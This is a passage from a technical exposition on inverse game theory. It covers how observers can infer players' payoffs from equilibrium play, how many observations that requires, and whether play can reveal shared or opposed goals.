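Ziani and colleagues tested their framework on a simulated game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm gets 0 if it stays out, 5 if it enters alone and −10 if both enter. This is the crossing game with the incentives multiplied by five, so $g = 5$ and $h = 10$. The observer knows that staying out is worth 0 and has to find the other two payoffs for each firm from 500 observations.

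Each observation came from a game whose payoffs from entering were randomly perturbed. The observer knew a limit that the sum of the squared perturbations would exceed only about 1% of the time. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected sum for 2,000 perturbations was 2,000 × 0.25 = 500, and the limit was 537.5.

In the runs with payoff shifters, less unobserved noise made the consistent set smaller. Larger known shifts, within reason, moved the set's centre closer to the true payoffs, because the firms then played equilibria that small shifts would not have produced. In the runs with observed average payoffs, more noise made the set larger and moved its centre away from the true payoffs.

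They also simulated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. Ten firms sold at a price of $1 - 0.05Q$, where $Q$ was their total output, and each firm $i$ had a constant cost $a_i$ per unit, close to 0.01. The observer knew the price formula and had to recover the costs. A firm can produce any amount, so there are infinitely many possible deviations, but with these prices and costs a single equation replaces all the inequalities. At its best output $q_i$, a firm gains nothing by producing slightly more or less:

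$$1 - 0.05\,Q - 0.05\,q_i = a_i.$$

If every cost were exactly 0.01, each firm would produce 1.8 units and the price would be 0.1.

The costs varied between observations with a standard deviation of 0.001. Averaged over ten underlying games, the diameter of the consistent set was 0.0033 with one observation, 0.00033 with ten and 0.000066 with 100. More observations narrow the set here because the costs, and so the outputs, differ slightly each time. Each observation reveals the costs in that version of the game, and the underlying costs must be close to all of them.

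The computation was also fast. A laptop found consistent costs for 50 firms in under 1.5 seconds on average, and the diameter took minutes.

This case is about as favourable as possible because the observer knows the revenue part of every firm's payoff and knows that costs are linear. Each firm therefore has one unknown, and each observation gives an equation for it. There is no reason to expect ten observations to narrow the set as much in a finite game with a payoff table of 100 entries, where most observations give only inequalities.

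### One outcome per market

Economists who study which firms enter which markets face a similar problem with less data. In each market they usually see only one joint action, the list of firms that entered, and not the distribution it came from. They assume that the unseen differences between markets follow a particular form of probability distribution, such as the normal, instead of bounding those differences. Many values of the payoff parameters may then fit the frequencies of outcomes across markets, in which case economists call the parameters partially identified.

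In *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) applied this approach to 2,742 US airline routes. They assumed that the airlines on each route play a pure Nash equilibrium, but made no assumption about which one. The choice could differ from route to route and depend on things the economist cannot see.

One method compares each outcome's observed frequency with two probabilities. An outcome must occur when it is the only equilibrium, so its frequency cannot be lower than the probability that it is the only equilibrium. It can occur only when it is an equilibrium, so its frequency cannot be higher than the probability that it is an equilibrium.

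For example, suppose two firms each earn $\varepsilon_i$ from serving a route alone and $\varepsilon_i - 1$ if the other firm serves it too, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal variables that only the firms observe. On 11.7 per cent of routes, both variables lie between 0 and 1, and either firm could serve the route alone in equilibrium. On another 30.4 per cent, the only equilibrium is for firm 1 to serve alone. Firm 1 should therefore serve alone on between 30.4 and 42.1 per cent of routes, depending on how often it is the one that serves when either firm could. If the observed frequency were 45 per cent, the economist could reject these payoffs. Repeating the test with values other than −1 for the competitive effect gives the set of values consistent with the observed frequency.

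According to Ciliberto and Tamer, the most useful data for shrinking this set are variables that affect one firm's profit without directly entering its rivals' profits, like a toll on one driver alone. With a high enough toll on driver 1, driver 1 would always yield, and driver 2's choice would then depend only on its own $g$. Ciliberto and Tamer prove that in a two-firm game, one such variable per firm is enough to identify the parameters uniquely if its values range widely enough. For the airline routes, they used the extra distance an airline would have to fly to connect through its nearest hub.

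The resulting set was small enough to support some conclusions. The confidence region for American Airlines' effect on its rivals' profits ran from −10.9 to −8.8 on the model's scale, and the region for small low-cost carriers ran from −19.6 to −14.6. These ranges don't overlap, so the economist can conclude that small low-cost carriers deter rivals more than American does, without knowing either effect exactly. Earlier studies had assumed that all airlines affect their rivals equally, which ensures that every equilibrium has the same number of entrants. Without that assumption, more than half of routes had equilibria with different numbers of entrants. The model fitted only moderately well, since the observed outcome was among its predicted equilibria on about a third of routes.

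Because this method tests each outcome separately, it can keep payoffs that don't fit all the frequencies at once. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, showed how to remove those payoffs. They allowed mixed as well as pure Nash equilibria and, like Ciliberto and Tamer, made no assumption about which equilibrium is played.

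In the example with two firms, allowing mixed equilibria means that between 25 and 28.4 per cent of routes are served by neither firm, and between 2.5 and 5 per cent by both. Suppose the observed frequencies are 28.4 per cent for neither and 2.5 per cent for both. Each is within its range, so the payoffs would pass the separate tests. But the two frequencies cannot occur together, because the firms would have to play the mixed equilibrium wherever there is a choice of equilibrium to produce the first, and never play it to produce the second.

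To rule out such combinations, Beresteanu and colleagues assign a weight to every outcome. For each possible value of the unseen payoffs, they find the highest weighted sum of outcome probabilities that any equilibrium gives, and then average these maximums over the unseen payoffs. A candidate set of payoffs fits if the observed frequencies, weighted the same way, sum to no more than this average for every possible choice of weights. A convex program can check this. In 360 simulated cases, the resulting region was between 20 and 97 per cent smaller than the one from separate tests, and the reduction was less than 25 per cent in only 6 per cent of cases.

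| | Equilibrium assumed | Choice between equilibria | Seen in each market | Unseen payoff differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziani and colleagues | Correlated | Unrestricted | Whole distribution | Within a known set |
| Ciliberto and Tamer | Pure Nash | Unrestricted | One joint action | Distribution of known form |
| Beresteanu and colleagues | Nash, pure or mixed | Unrestricted | One joint action | Distribution of known form |

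To check a candidate, Beresteanu and colleagues have to compute all the game's equilibria for many values of the unseen payoffs, which limits their method to games with few players and actions. Ziani and colleagues don't have to compute any equilibria, because their observer already knows which one the players chose in each market.

A single joint action reveals the players' equilibrium only if that equilibrium is pure. If the airlines play pure equilibria, as Ciliberto and Tamer assume, an economist could apply the linear programs to their routes too, but would need a credible bound on how much unseen profits vary between routes.

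## How many recorded actions are needed

An observer has to estimate the distribution of play from a record of actions, so the consistent set calculated from that distribution is also an estimate. Barbara and colleagues worked out how many actions the record must contain for the estimated set to be accurate.

The game has two players, each with $n$ actions, and every payoff lies between −1 and 1. The players choose independently and follow the same Nash equilibrium each time, while an observer records $T$ joint actions. The observer wants a set within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true consistent set, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the observer accepts up to a 5 per cent chance that the set is off by more than 0.1. Earlier sections used $\varepsilon$ for the regret an observer tolerates, which will now be written $\alpha$.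 Since the observer doesn't know in advance which equilibrium the players follow, $T$ must be large enough for the equilibrium that needs the most observations.

Driver 1's payoffs at the crossing fit this range when they are written so that each column averages zero, which leaves $g = 1$ and $h = 2$ unchanged.

### The distance between two sets

The distance between two payoff functions is the largest difference in any single payoff. The Hausdorff distance between two sets of payoff functions is the largest distance from any function in either set to the nearest function in the other.

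A small Hausdorff distance rules out two kinds of error. An estimate containing only all-zero payoffs would include nothing inconsistent but miss almost everything that is consistent, while one containing every possible payoff function would miss nothing but include far too much. The diameter describes a single set, whereas the Hausdorff distance compares two.

An observer can achieve an accuracy of 1/2 on this scale without any data, so that accuracy is worthless. The observer can report the set of all payoff functions with entries between −1/2 and 1/2, which is within 1/2 of every consistent set. Halving any consistent payoff function brings it into the reported set and moves no entry by more than 1/2, and every function in the reported set is within 1/2 of the all-zero payoff function, which is always consistent.

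### Inserting the observed frequencies

The observer uses the frequency of each player's actions as an estimate of that player's equilibrium strategy, then substitutes these frequencies into the linear conditions for Nash equilibrium. The resulting equations and inequalities describe the estimated set. Because the observer counts each player's actions separately, the estimated distribution is always a product of independent strategies, even if the recorded pairs are slightly correlated by chance.

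Suppose the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, in which each yields with probability 2/3, and driver 2 yields in 140 of 200 recorded crossings. The expected number is about 133, so the error is one standard deviation, which is typical. Driver 1 must be indifferent, so the observer calculates $0.7g = 0.3h$, or $h = \tfrac{7}{3}g$, although the true condition is $h = 2g$.

The estimated line is slightly too steep. The true line extends to $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, since no two payoffs can differ by more than 2. The same limit on $h$ applies to the estimated line, where it keeps $g$ from exceeding 6/7. At the nearest estimated payoffs, $g$ is therefore 1/7 smaller. Splitting this change between the two payoffs that make up $g$ moves each by 1/14, so the Hausdorff distance is about 0.07. Errors in frequencies shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the typical error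 would take four times as many observations, or 800 crossings.

### Actions that players rarely take

Every method, including this estimator, can fail badly when a player rarely takes some action, because the consistent set can jump when an action's probability rises even slightly above zero. As we saw earlier, when driver 2 always yields, driver 1's consistent set is $g \ge 0$ if driver 1 always goes, but only $g = 0$ if driver 1 yields with some small probability $\pi$.

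The Hausdorff distance between these two sets is 1, however small $\pi$ is. The first set contains a driver who, when the other driver yields, gets 1 from going and −1 from yielding. The nearest indifferent driver gets 0 from both, so each payoff differs by 1.

But the two behaviours produce almost the same records. If driver 1 yields once in a thousand crossings on average, a record of 1,000 crossings contains no yields 37 per cent of the time. An observer with such a record cannot tell which set is correct. Barbara and colleagues prove that the average number of observations must be at least

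$$\frac{\log\frac{1}{4\delta}}{\log\frac{1}{1-\pi}},$$

even if the observer can decide when to stop recording. (Logarithms here are natural.) For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1,600 crossings if $\pi$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. Since $\pi$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed length of record is enough for every exact equilibrium.

They state this for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, but it can hold only up to 1/2, since larger errors can be avoided without data.

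The same jump makes the estimate fragile. If driver 1 goes 999 times and yields once, the estimated set shrinks from $g \ge 0$ to $g = 0$. The single yield might be a slip or a recording error, but it would rule out every payoff for which driver 1 prefers going.

### When every action in use is fairly common

One remedy is to assume that any action a player uses at all has probability at least $\pi_{\min}$, a number the observer knows. Some actions may still have probability zero. The number of observations then needs to grow as

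$$\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}} \;+\; \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use. A record of length $T$ misses an action of probability $\pi_{\min}$ with probability $(1-\pi_{\min})^T$, and each player has at most $n$ actions that could be missed. With ten actions each, $\pi_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the proof requires 666 observations for this step. Halving $\pi_{\min}$ roughly doubles that number, but requiring greater accuracy doesn't change it.

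The second term is the cost of estimating the frequencies. To derive it, take any payoff function for player 1 that is consistent with the true play. Under the estimated frequencies of player 2, the actions that player 1 uses no longer have exactly equal expected payoffs. We can repair this in three steps:

1. Lower the payoffs of the better actions in use until all actions in use are equally good.
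2. Lower the payoffs of unused actions enough that none of them becomes attractive.
3. Scale everything down slightly so that all payoffs still lie between −1 and 1.

The repair changes each payoff by at most four times the sum of the absolute errors in player 2's estimated frequencies. The same argument works in the other direction, from the estimated set to the true one. In the example with 200 crossings, both of driver 2's frequencies were off by 1/30, so the bound is 4/15, or about 0.27, while the actual distance was 0.07.

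Player 1's consistent set therefore depends on how accurately the observer knows player 2's frequencies. The observer needs player 1's own frequencies only to identify which actions player 1 uses.

The total error in $n$ frequencies is typically of order $\sqrt{n/T}$, so the second term contains $n/\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this term. Greater confidence requires far fewer additional observations. With $n = 10$, reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises $n + \log(1/\delta)$ only from 13.0 to 16.9.

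Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/384. The rate also holds for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. That case needs a further argument because a single payoff table must satisfy both players' conditions, and a change that restores one player's conditions can violate the other's. Barbara and colleagues therefore replace the true frequencies with the estimated ones for one player at a time.

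The rate shows how the required number of observations grows, but it is a poor guide to how many a particular study needs. With ten actions per player, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the explicit formula in the proof gives about 15 million, much of it due to generous rounding. If the observer already knows which actions are in use, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on random fluctuations, reduces the number to about 52,000. The lower bound for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shows only that some games need at least ten observations.

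### When players are only approximately in equilibrium

The other remedy is to assume only that neither player could gain more than $\alpha$ by changing only its own strategy. We then estimate all payoff functions for which the observed play is such an approximate equilibrium.

Suppose again that driver 2 always yields and driver 1 yields with probability $\pi$. By always going, driver 1 would gain $\pi g$ on average, and by always yielding it would gain $-(1-\pi)g$. Neither may exceed $\alpha$, so

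$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-\pi} \;\le\; g \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

Since $g$ cannot exceed 2, the upper limit matters only if $\pi$ is greater than $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\pi = 0.001$, the limit is 10, so $g$ only has to be at least about −0.01. The same is true if driver 1 always goes. A very rare action lowers the average payoff only slightly, even if it is a bad mistake, so the observer no longer has to know whether it ever happens.

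The required number of observations now grows as

$$\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\alpha}.$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ still quadruples the number of actions needed, and halving $\alpha$ doubles it. The factor $1/\alpha$ comes from actions whose probability is close to $\alpha/2$, where the upper limit on $g$ begins to matter. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $g$ can be as high as 2 if driver 1 yields 5 per cent of the time, but at most 1.54 if the figure is 6.5 per cent. The two sets are 0.23 apart, so an observer who wants an accuracy of 0.1 has to tell 5 per cent from 6.5 per cent. The standard error of the frequency falls to 1.5 percentage points after about 210 crossings.

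With $\alpha = 0.01$, the same two limits on $g$ correspond to yielding 0.5 and 0.65 per cent of the time, so the standard error has to be ten times smaller. For the same number of crossings, a rarer event has a smaller standard error, but not ten times smaller. The observer therefore needs about 2,200 crossings, about ten times as many as with $\alpha = 0.1$.

It is harder to show that the required number of recorded actions grows no faster than $1/\alpha$. If a payoff function is consistent with the true play but gives a player regret $\alpha + r$ under the estimated frequencies, multiplying all the player's payoffs by $\alpha/(\alpha + r)$ brings the regret back to $\alpha$ and changes no payoff by more than $r/\alpha$. The total error in the frequencies, of order $\sqrt{n/T}$, gives a crude bound on $r$, but with that bound the required number would grow as $1/\alpha^2$.

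Barbara and colleagues improve on this by using the fact that a player with little regret can only rarely choose actions much worse than the best alternative. Actions that do worse than the best alternative by 2, the largest possible gap, can have a total probability of at most $\alpha/2$. The observed frequency of such a rare group of actions is off by only about $\sqrt{\alpha/T}$. Allowing for every possible group gives an excess regret $r$ of order $\sqrt{\alpha(n+\log(1/\delta))/T}$. Dividing $r$ by $\alpha$ and requiring the result to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the rate above.

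Actions that never appear in the record add a term of order $\sqrt{n}\,\log(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon\alpha)$. This term is no larger than the main one when $\varepsilon$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in that range the upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors. The lower bound also requires $\varepsilon \le 1/128$ and $\alpha < 1/4$. With ten actions per player, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.32, so $1/128$ is the stricter limit.

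| | Exact equilibrium, actions in use have probability at least $\pi_{\min}$ | $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ | Second term quadruples | Main term quadruples |
| Effect of halving $\pi_{\min}$ or $\alpha$ | First term roughly doubles | Both terms double |
| Upper and lower bounds match | For $\varepsilon < 1/384$, up to logarithmic factors | For $\varepsilon \le 1/128$ and up to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

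An observer who believes the players are in exact equilibrium can still use the approximate version. Barbara and colleagues suggest this for cases where a minimum probability would be too strong an assumption. The larger set also contains the true payoffs, so the observer loses precision but doesn't exclude them by design. For the mixed equilibrium at the crossing, the line $h = 2g$ widens into the strip we saw earlier. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the number of recorded actions needed but makes the strip twice as thick.

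The observer cannot determine safe values of $\pi_{\min}$ and $\alpha$ from the record alone and needs other knowledge of the players. An action with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in a record of 10,000 crossings. The record doesn't limit the players' regret either, since any behaviour has zero regret if all payoffs are zero.

### What a longer record cannot do

A longer record locates the consistent set more precisely but doesn't shrink the true set. After 200 crossings, the observer's estimate for the mixed equilibrium was the line $h = \tfrac{7}{3}g$. After 200 million, it would be almost exactly $h = 2g$. Both lines include payoffs for drivers who want to do the opposite of the other driver and for drivers who want to match.

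An accurate estimate can also exclude the true payoffs. The point $g = 1$, $h = 2$ is close to the line $h = \tfrac{7}{3}g$ but not on it. To include the true payoffs, an observer can expand the estimated set to contain every payoff function within $\varepsilon$ of it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this larger set contains the whole true set, and every payoff function in it is within $2\varepsilon$ of a consistent one.

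*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* includes such a margin in its estimate for noisy players in zero-sum games. The estimate is the set of all parameters that satisfy the equilibrium equations to within a chosen tolerance. As the record grows, the tolerance can shrink, and the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true set falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the equations leave several parameters possible, the estimated set converges to all of them. Rare actions are a problem here too, because the equations contain logarithms of the frequencies, and a small error in a tiny frequency changes its logarithm a great deal.

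### Correlated play and other open cases

The rates of Barbara and colleagues are for the hardest equilibria and don't show how many fewer recorded actions could suffice for easier ones. They also don't cover games with infinitely many actions, or players whose strategies change as they learn.

Finding such rates for correlated equilibrium is another open problem, and nobody appears to have published any as of October 2026. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues estimate the most likely payoff parameters from correlated play, not the entire set of parameters consistent with it. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) also estimates a single value of the parameters, one that makes all the observed choices approximate equilibria.

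The crossing example shows that the extension is not routine. Suppose the drivers play the mixed equilibrium 900 times. The expected counts are 400 for (yield, yield), 200 each for (yield, go) and (go, yield), and 100 for (go, go). The observer records 405, 195, 195 and 105.

Each driver yielded exactly 600 times, so an observer who assumes Nash equilibrium obtains the correct line, $h = 2g$. An observer who assumes correlated equilibrium inserts the joint frequencies instead, and obtains for driver 1

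$$-405g + 195h \ge 0, \qquad 195g - 105h \ge 0.$$

The true values $g = 1$ and $h = 2$ violate the first condition, since $-405 + 390 = -15$. But $g = -1$ and $h = -2$ satisfy both conditions, so the observer would conclude that driver 1 wants to match the other driver. With counts of 395, 205, 205 and 95, the observer would conclude the opposite.

A longer record wouldn't solve this problem. The two conditions leave a full line only if the recorded actions are exactly independent, and any chance correlation removes half of it. The Hausdorff distance from the true set is then 1. No other method can avoid this for exact correlated equilibrium, because slight correlations in opposite directions are almost indistinguishable but have consistent sets on opposite sides of the origin. Requiring every joint action to have some minimum probability doesn't help, since each one here already has a probability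 of at least 1/9. Tolerating some regret does help. With $\alpha = 15/900$, or 1/60, both kinds of driver would fit either record.

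## Whether play reveals shared or opposed goals

An observer may only need to know whether the players want the same thing, not their exact payoffs. Observed play may not reveal this, since two vans from one company might behave at a crossing as two rival taxis do. Players have a common goal if their payoffs are identical, so that $u_1(a) = u_2(a)$ for every joint action $a$. They have opposed goals if the game is zero-sum, so that $u_1(a) = -u_2(a)$. Most games lie in between. In an exact potential game, for example, when one player changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as a common function $\Phi$, although the players' payoffs may differ.

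### Adding a structure to the linear program

The observer can test for identical or zero-sum payoffs by adding the corresponding equation to the linear program. For an exact potential game, Ziani and colleagues add an unknown $\Phi(x,z)$ for each joint action and require

$$\Phi(x,z) - \Phi(y,z) = u_1(x,z) - u_1(y,z),$$
$$\Phi(x,z) - \Phi(x,w) = u_2(x,z) - u_2(x,w)$$

for all actions $x, y$ of player 1 and $z, w$ of player 2. The program stays linear, but the observer now has to solve for both players together. If it has no solution, no game with that structure explains the play.

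All-zero payoffs pass all three tests, so the tests are informative only if the observer excludes constant payoffs.

The correlated equilibrium at the crossing puts probability 1/3 on each joint action other than (go, go), and it requires $0 \le g \le h$ for each driver. If the drivers share a payoff of 1 when both yield, 2 when exactly one goes and 0 when both go, then $g = 2 - 1 = 1$ and $h = 2 - 0 = 2$ for both. This satisfies the condition, so a common goal can explain the play.

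Now suppose driver 1 receives $v$ and driver 2 receives $-v$. The drivers' gains are

$$g_1 = v(\text{go},\text{yield}) - v(\text{yield},\text{yield}), \qquad h_1 = v(\text{yield},\text{go}) - v(\text{go},\text{go}),$$
$$g_2 = v(\text{yield},\text{yield}) - v(\text{yield},\text{go}), \qquad h_2 = v(\text{go},\text{go}) - v(\text{go},\text{yield}).$$

Across the four gains, each value of $v$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the gains add up to zero. Equilibrium requires each gain to be at least zero, so all four equal zero and $v$ is constant. Opposed goals are therefore consistent with this play only if both drivers are indifferent among all four outcomes.

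The other two observations of the crossing are less informative. If the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, their play fits a zero-sum game in which $v$ is 0 if both yield, 1 if exactly one goes and −1 if both go. When the other driver yields two thirds of the time, driver 1 expects 1/3 from either action and driver 2 expects −1/3.

| Observed play | Common goal | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Always (go, yield) | Fits | Fits |
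| Mixed Nash | Fits | Fits |
| Correlated, 1/3 each | Fits | Fits only with constant payoffs |

The result for mixed play holds in any two-player game in which both players use all their actions. Let $a(x)$ be numbers, not all zero, that average zero over player 1's strategy, and let $b(z)$ be numbers, not all zero, that average zero over player 2's. Whichever action a player takes, the payoff $a(x)\,b(z)$ then averages zero over the other player's strategy. Each player is therefore indifferent among their actions, both when the two share this payoff and when one receives what the other loses, so a single equilibrium of this kind cannot reveal whether their goals are shared or opposed.

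### Ruling out opposed goals

Two pure equilibria of the same game can rule out opposed goals. Suppose the drivers sometimes settle on (go, yield) and sometimes on (yield, go). In a zero-sum game, the first requires $v(\text{go},\text{yield}) \ge v(\text{yield},\text{yield})$ for driver 1 and $v(\text{go},\text{go}) \ge v(\text{go},\text{yield})$ for driver 2. Adding the two conditions for (yield, go) gives

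$$v(\text{go},\text{yield}) \ge v(\text{yield},\text{yield}) \ge v(\text{yield},\text{go}) \ge v(\text{go},\text{go}) \ge v(\text{go},\text{yield}),$$

so all four values are equal. Both yielding and both going would then be equilibria too, and an observer who knows that they aren't can reject a zero-sum game.

Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, calls this property interchangeability, meaning that if two joint actions are equilibria, swapping one player's action between them gives another equilibrium. He considers an observer who sees all the pure equilibria of a two-player game and of every smaller game in which the players have only some of their actions. If some game fits these observations, a zero-sum game fits them exactly when the equilibria are interchangeable.

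Few observers have such complete data. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* considers an observer who sees one choice in each of several smaller games, any two of which are either nested or share no joint actions. Suppose also that whenever the choice in a larger game was available in a smaller one, the players chose it there too. Then if any game makes all the choices strict equilibria, a zero-sum game does too. An experimenter who keeps adding actions to a small game and records one choice each time can therefore refute opposed goals only if the players switch to a joint action they could have chosen earlier. For example, if they choose (go, yield) and then switch to (yield, go) when a third action is added, both must be strict equilibria of the original game, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

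Games that partly overlap can provide the missing evidence. In an example from Lee, player 1 has actions U, M and D, and player 2 has L, C and R. The players choose (M, R) when D is unavailable and (U, C) when L is unavailable. Both pairs must remain equilibria when neither D nor L is available. If the game were zero-sum, (U, R) and (M, C) would then also be equilibria, but the choices made when only one player has alternatives rule this out.

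Knowing the monetary payoffs isn't enough to tell whether the players' goals are shared or opposed, because they may care about something other than money. Lee points out that players who care only about doing better than their opponent turn a symmetric game into a zero-sum one. If the payoffs at the crossing were money, a driver with this motive would value going alone at 7 − 2 = 5, yielding alone at −5, and the other two outcomes at 0. Going would be better whatever the other driver did, so both would always go. Any equilibrium in which the drivers sometimes yield therefore rules out this motive.

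Ziani and colleagues tested for opposed goals in simulations of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. They measured a game's distance from zero-sum by adding up the size of $u_1 + u_2$ over all joint actions:

$$\sum_a |u_1(a) + u_2(a)|.$$

For each limit on this distance, they found the smallest perturbations that could explain 500 observations, and rejected the limit if those perturbations were implausibly large. When the observer also saw average payoffs, no game with a distance below 21 explained the data. With payoff shifters instead of average payoffs, this lower bound was 15.

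These distances are large compared with the payoffs. If the underlying game had the same payoffs as the paper's other simulations (5 for entering alone, −10 if both enter), its distance from zero-sum is 0 + 5 + 5 + 20 = 30. Bonuses that depend only on the other firm's action cannot lower this, because when each firm has two actions the distance is always at least $|g_1 + h_1 + g_2 + h_2|$, which is also 30 here. The data therefore clearly ruled out opposed goals, even though the observer did not know the form of the game.

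### Common goals and separate goals

Ruling out opposed goals doesn't show that the players share a goal. In an exact potential game, no equilibrium data can distinguish the players' separate payoffs from a common payoff equal to $\Phi$. When player $i$ changes its own action, $u_i$ and $\Phi$ change by the same amount, so the difference between them depends only on the others' actions:

$$u_i(a) = \Phi(a) + c_i(a_{-i}).$$

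The separate payoffs are therefore strategically equivalent to the common payoff and have the same equilibria. Because the equivalence requires no rescaling, every regret is also the same, so the approximate equilibria match for any tolerated regret. Adding a known toll to both games doesn't distinguish them either, because it changes the regrets in both equally.

At the crossing, $\Phi$ is the shared payoff of 1, 2 or 0 from the test above. A driver's true payoff is $\Phi$, plus 5 if the other driver yields. The drivers don't care about each other, but they play exactly as if they shared one goal.

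The two firms deciding whether to enter also look like a team. Their potential is 0 if neither enters, 5 if one does and −5 if both do. This differs from their total profit, which is −20 if both enter. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm stays out with probability 2/3 when it maximizes its own profit, but would stay out with probability 5/6 if both maximized total profit. An observer would need to know the profits, as well as the entry decisions, to tell these cases apart.

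The correlated equilibrium at the crossing leaves the observer even less choice. If each driver cares about its own action in at least one situation, all payoffs consistent with play can be turned into a common-payoff game by rescaling and adding bonuses. When each driver has two actions, an exact potential exists whenever $g_1 + h_1 = g_2 + h_2$. Both sums are positive here, so rescaling one driver's payoffs can always make them equal.

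*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a test of whether players who choose quantities as outside conditions change are playing a potential game. If the potential is smooth and strictly concave, the equilibrium is the unique point that maximizes it, so the observer can adapt Afriat's test for a single consumer. Some data fail this test, whereas the conditions for an unrestricted game may hold for any data. But data that pass could come from players with separate payoffs or a common one.

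A common goal is hard to refute when the players always have the same actions available. If the observer sees several strict pure equilibria, a common payoff of 1 at each of them and 0 elsewhere explains them all. Restricting one player at a time can refute a common goal. Suppose driver 1 copies driver 2 whenever driver 2's action is fixed, and driver 2 does the opposite of driver 1 whenever driver 1's action is fixed. Starting from (yield, yield), driver 2 would switch to going, then driver 1 to going, then driver 2 to yielding, then driver 1 to yielding. Each switch would have to raise the common payoff, which is impossible because the drivers end where they began.

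*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) identifies games that are strategically equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. For example, suppose each of two drivers gains 1 by going, whatever the other does. Both could receive a payoff equal to the number of drivers who go. Alternatively, each could receive 1 for going and lose 1 if the other goes, so that their payoffs sum to zero. Even an observer who knew how much each driver would gain from every unilateral change could not tell whether their goals were shared or opposed.

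In a two-player game with ten actions each, 180 payoff dimensions affect incentives, 90 per player. Exact potential games span 99 of these dimensions. Games that are zero-sum apart from payoff terms that don't affect incentives also span 99, and the two families share 18. Candogan and colleagues divide any finite game into a potential part, a harmonic part that represents conflict, and a nonstrategic part that doesn't affect incentives.

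### Why welfare remains unknown

The nonstrategic part can determine which outcome is best for the players. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 5, and one who cooperates alone gets 0. Subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates reduces the payoff from mutual cooperation to 0, so both players do better under mutual defection, which still gives them 1 each.

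| Outcome for a player | Original payoff | After subtracting 3 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Defects alone | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In every column, a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in all three games. In the original game, mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. After the subtraction, each player gets 1 from mutual defection and 0 from mutual cooperation. If both players receive the potential as their payoff, mutual defection is the best possible outcome.

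The problem also affects policy. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) uses data from an experiment in rural Kenya that varied the price of mosquito nets. A household may be more willing to buy a net if its neighbours do, either because it enjoys conforming or because it fears that their nets will drive mosquitoes towards unprotected homes.

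Suppose buying a mosquito net becomes 2 units more attractive when all the neighbours buy one. The neighbours' purchases might raise a buyer's payoff by 2 without affecting non-buyers, or lower a non-buyer's payoff by 2 without affecting buyers. Both explanations predict the same demand. But if a subsidy covers only some households, those who go without nets lose nothing under the first explanation and are harmed under the second. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the same estimated interaction was compatible with both positive and negative total effects on welfare. Choice data gave only bounds on the average effect, and these bounds widened as the interaction grew stronger. The researchers suggest surveying households' beliefs to measure the two mechanisms separately.

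### Evidence that could separate the cases

An observer who measures payoffs can learn the bonuses that equilibrium play leaves unknown. If driver 1 gets 7 and driver 2 gets 2 from (go, yield), for example, the drivers don't have identical payoffs. But the measurements must reflect what the players care about. Comparing or adding their payoffs also requires a common unit, which can't be inferred from play alone because multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change the equilibria.

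One can also observe the same player with different partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model a player's payoff as its own reward plus $\lambda$ times the average reward of the others. With $n$ players, the game is zero-sum if everyone has $\lambda = -1$, and all payoffs are identical if everyone has $\lambda = n - 1$.

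At the crossing with $\lambda = 0.1$, driver 1 has $g = 1 + 0.1(2 - 6) = 0.6$ and $h = 2 + 0.1(7 - 0) = 2.7$. A selfish driver could have the same values. But if the other driver is replaced by someone in a hurry, who gets 12 instead of 7 by going alone, the altruistic driver's $h$ rises to 3.2, while the selfish driver's stays at 2.7.

Villin and Dimitrakakis study games in which actions affect later situations and players are in a noisy form of equilibrium. They prove that observing each player in two sufficiently different groups can identify its own rewards up to a constant, and report that not knowing $\lambda$ adds no further ambiguity. They assume that players know one another's rewards, that players are equally altruistic towards everyone, and that a player's own reward depends only on its own action and the current situation. Because of the last assumption, altruism in a game played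 once would add only a bonus that the player cannot affect, so changing partners would reveal nothing.

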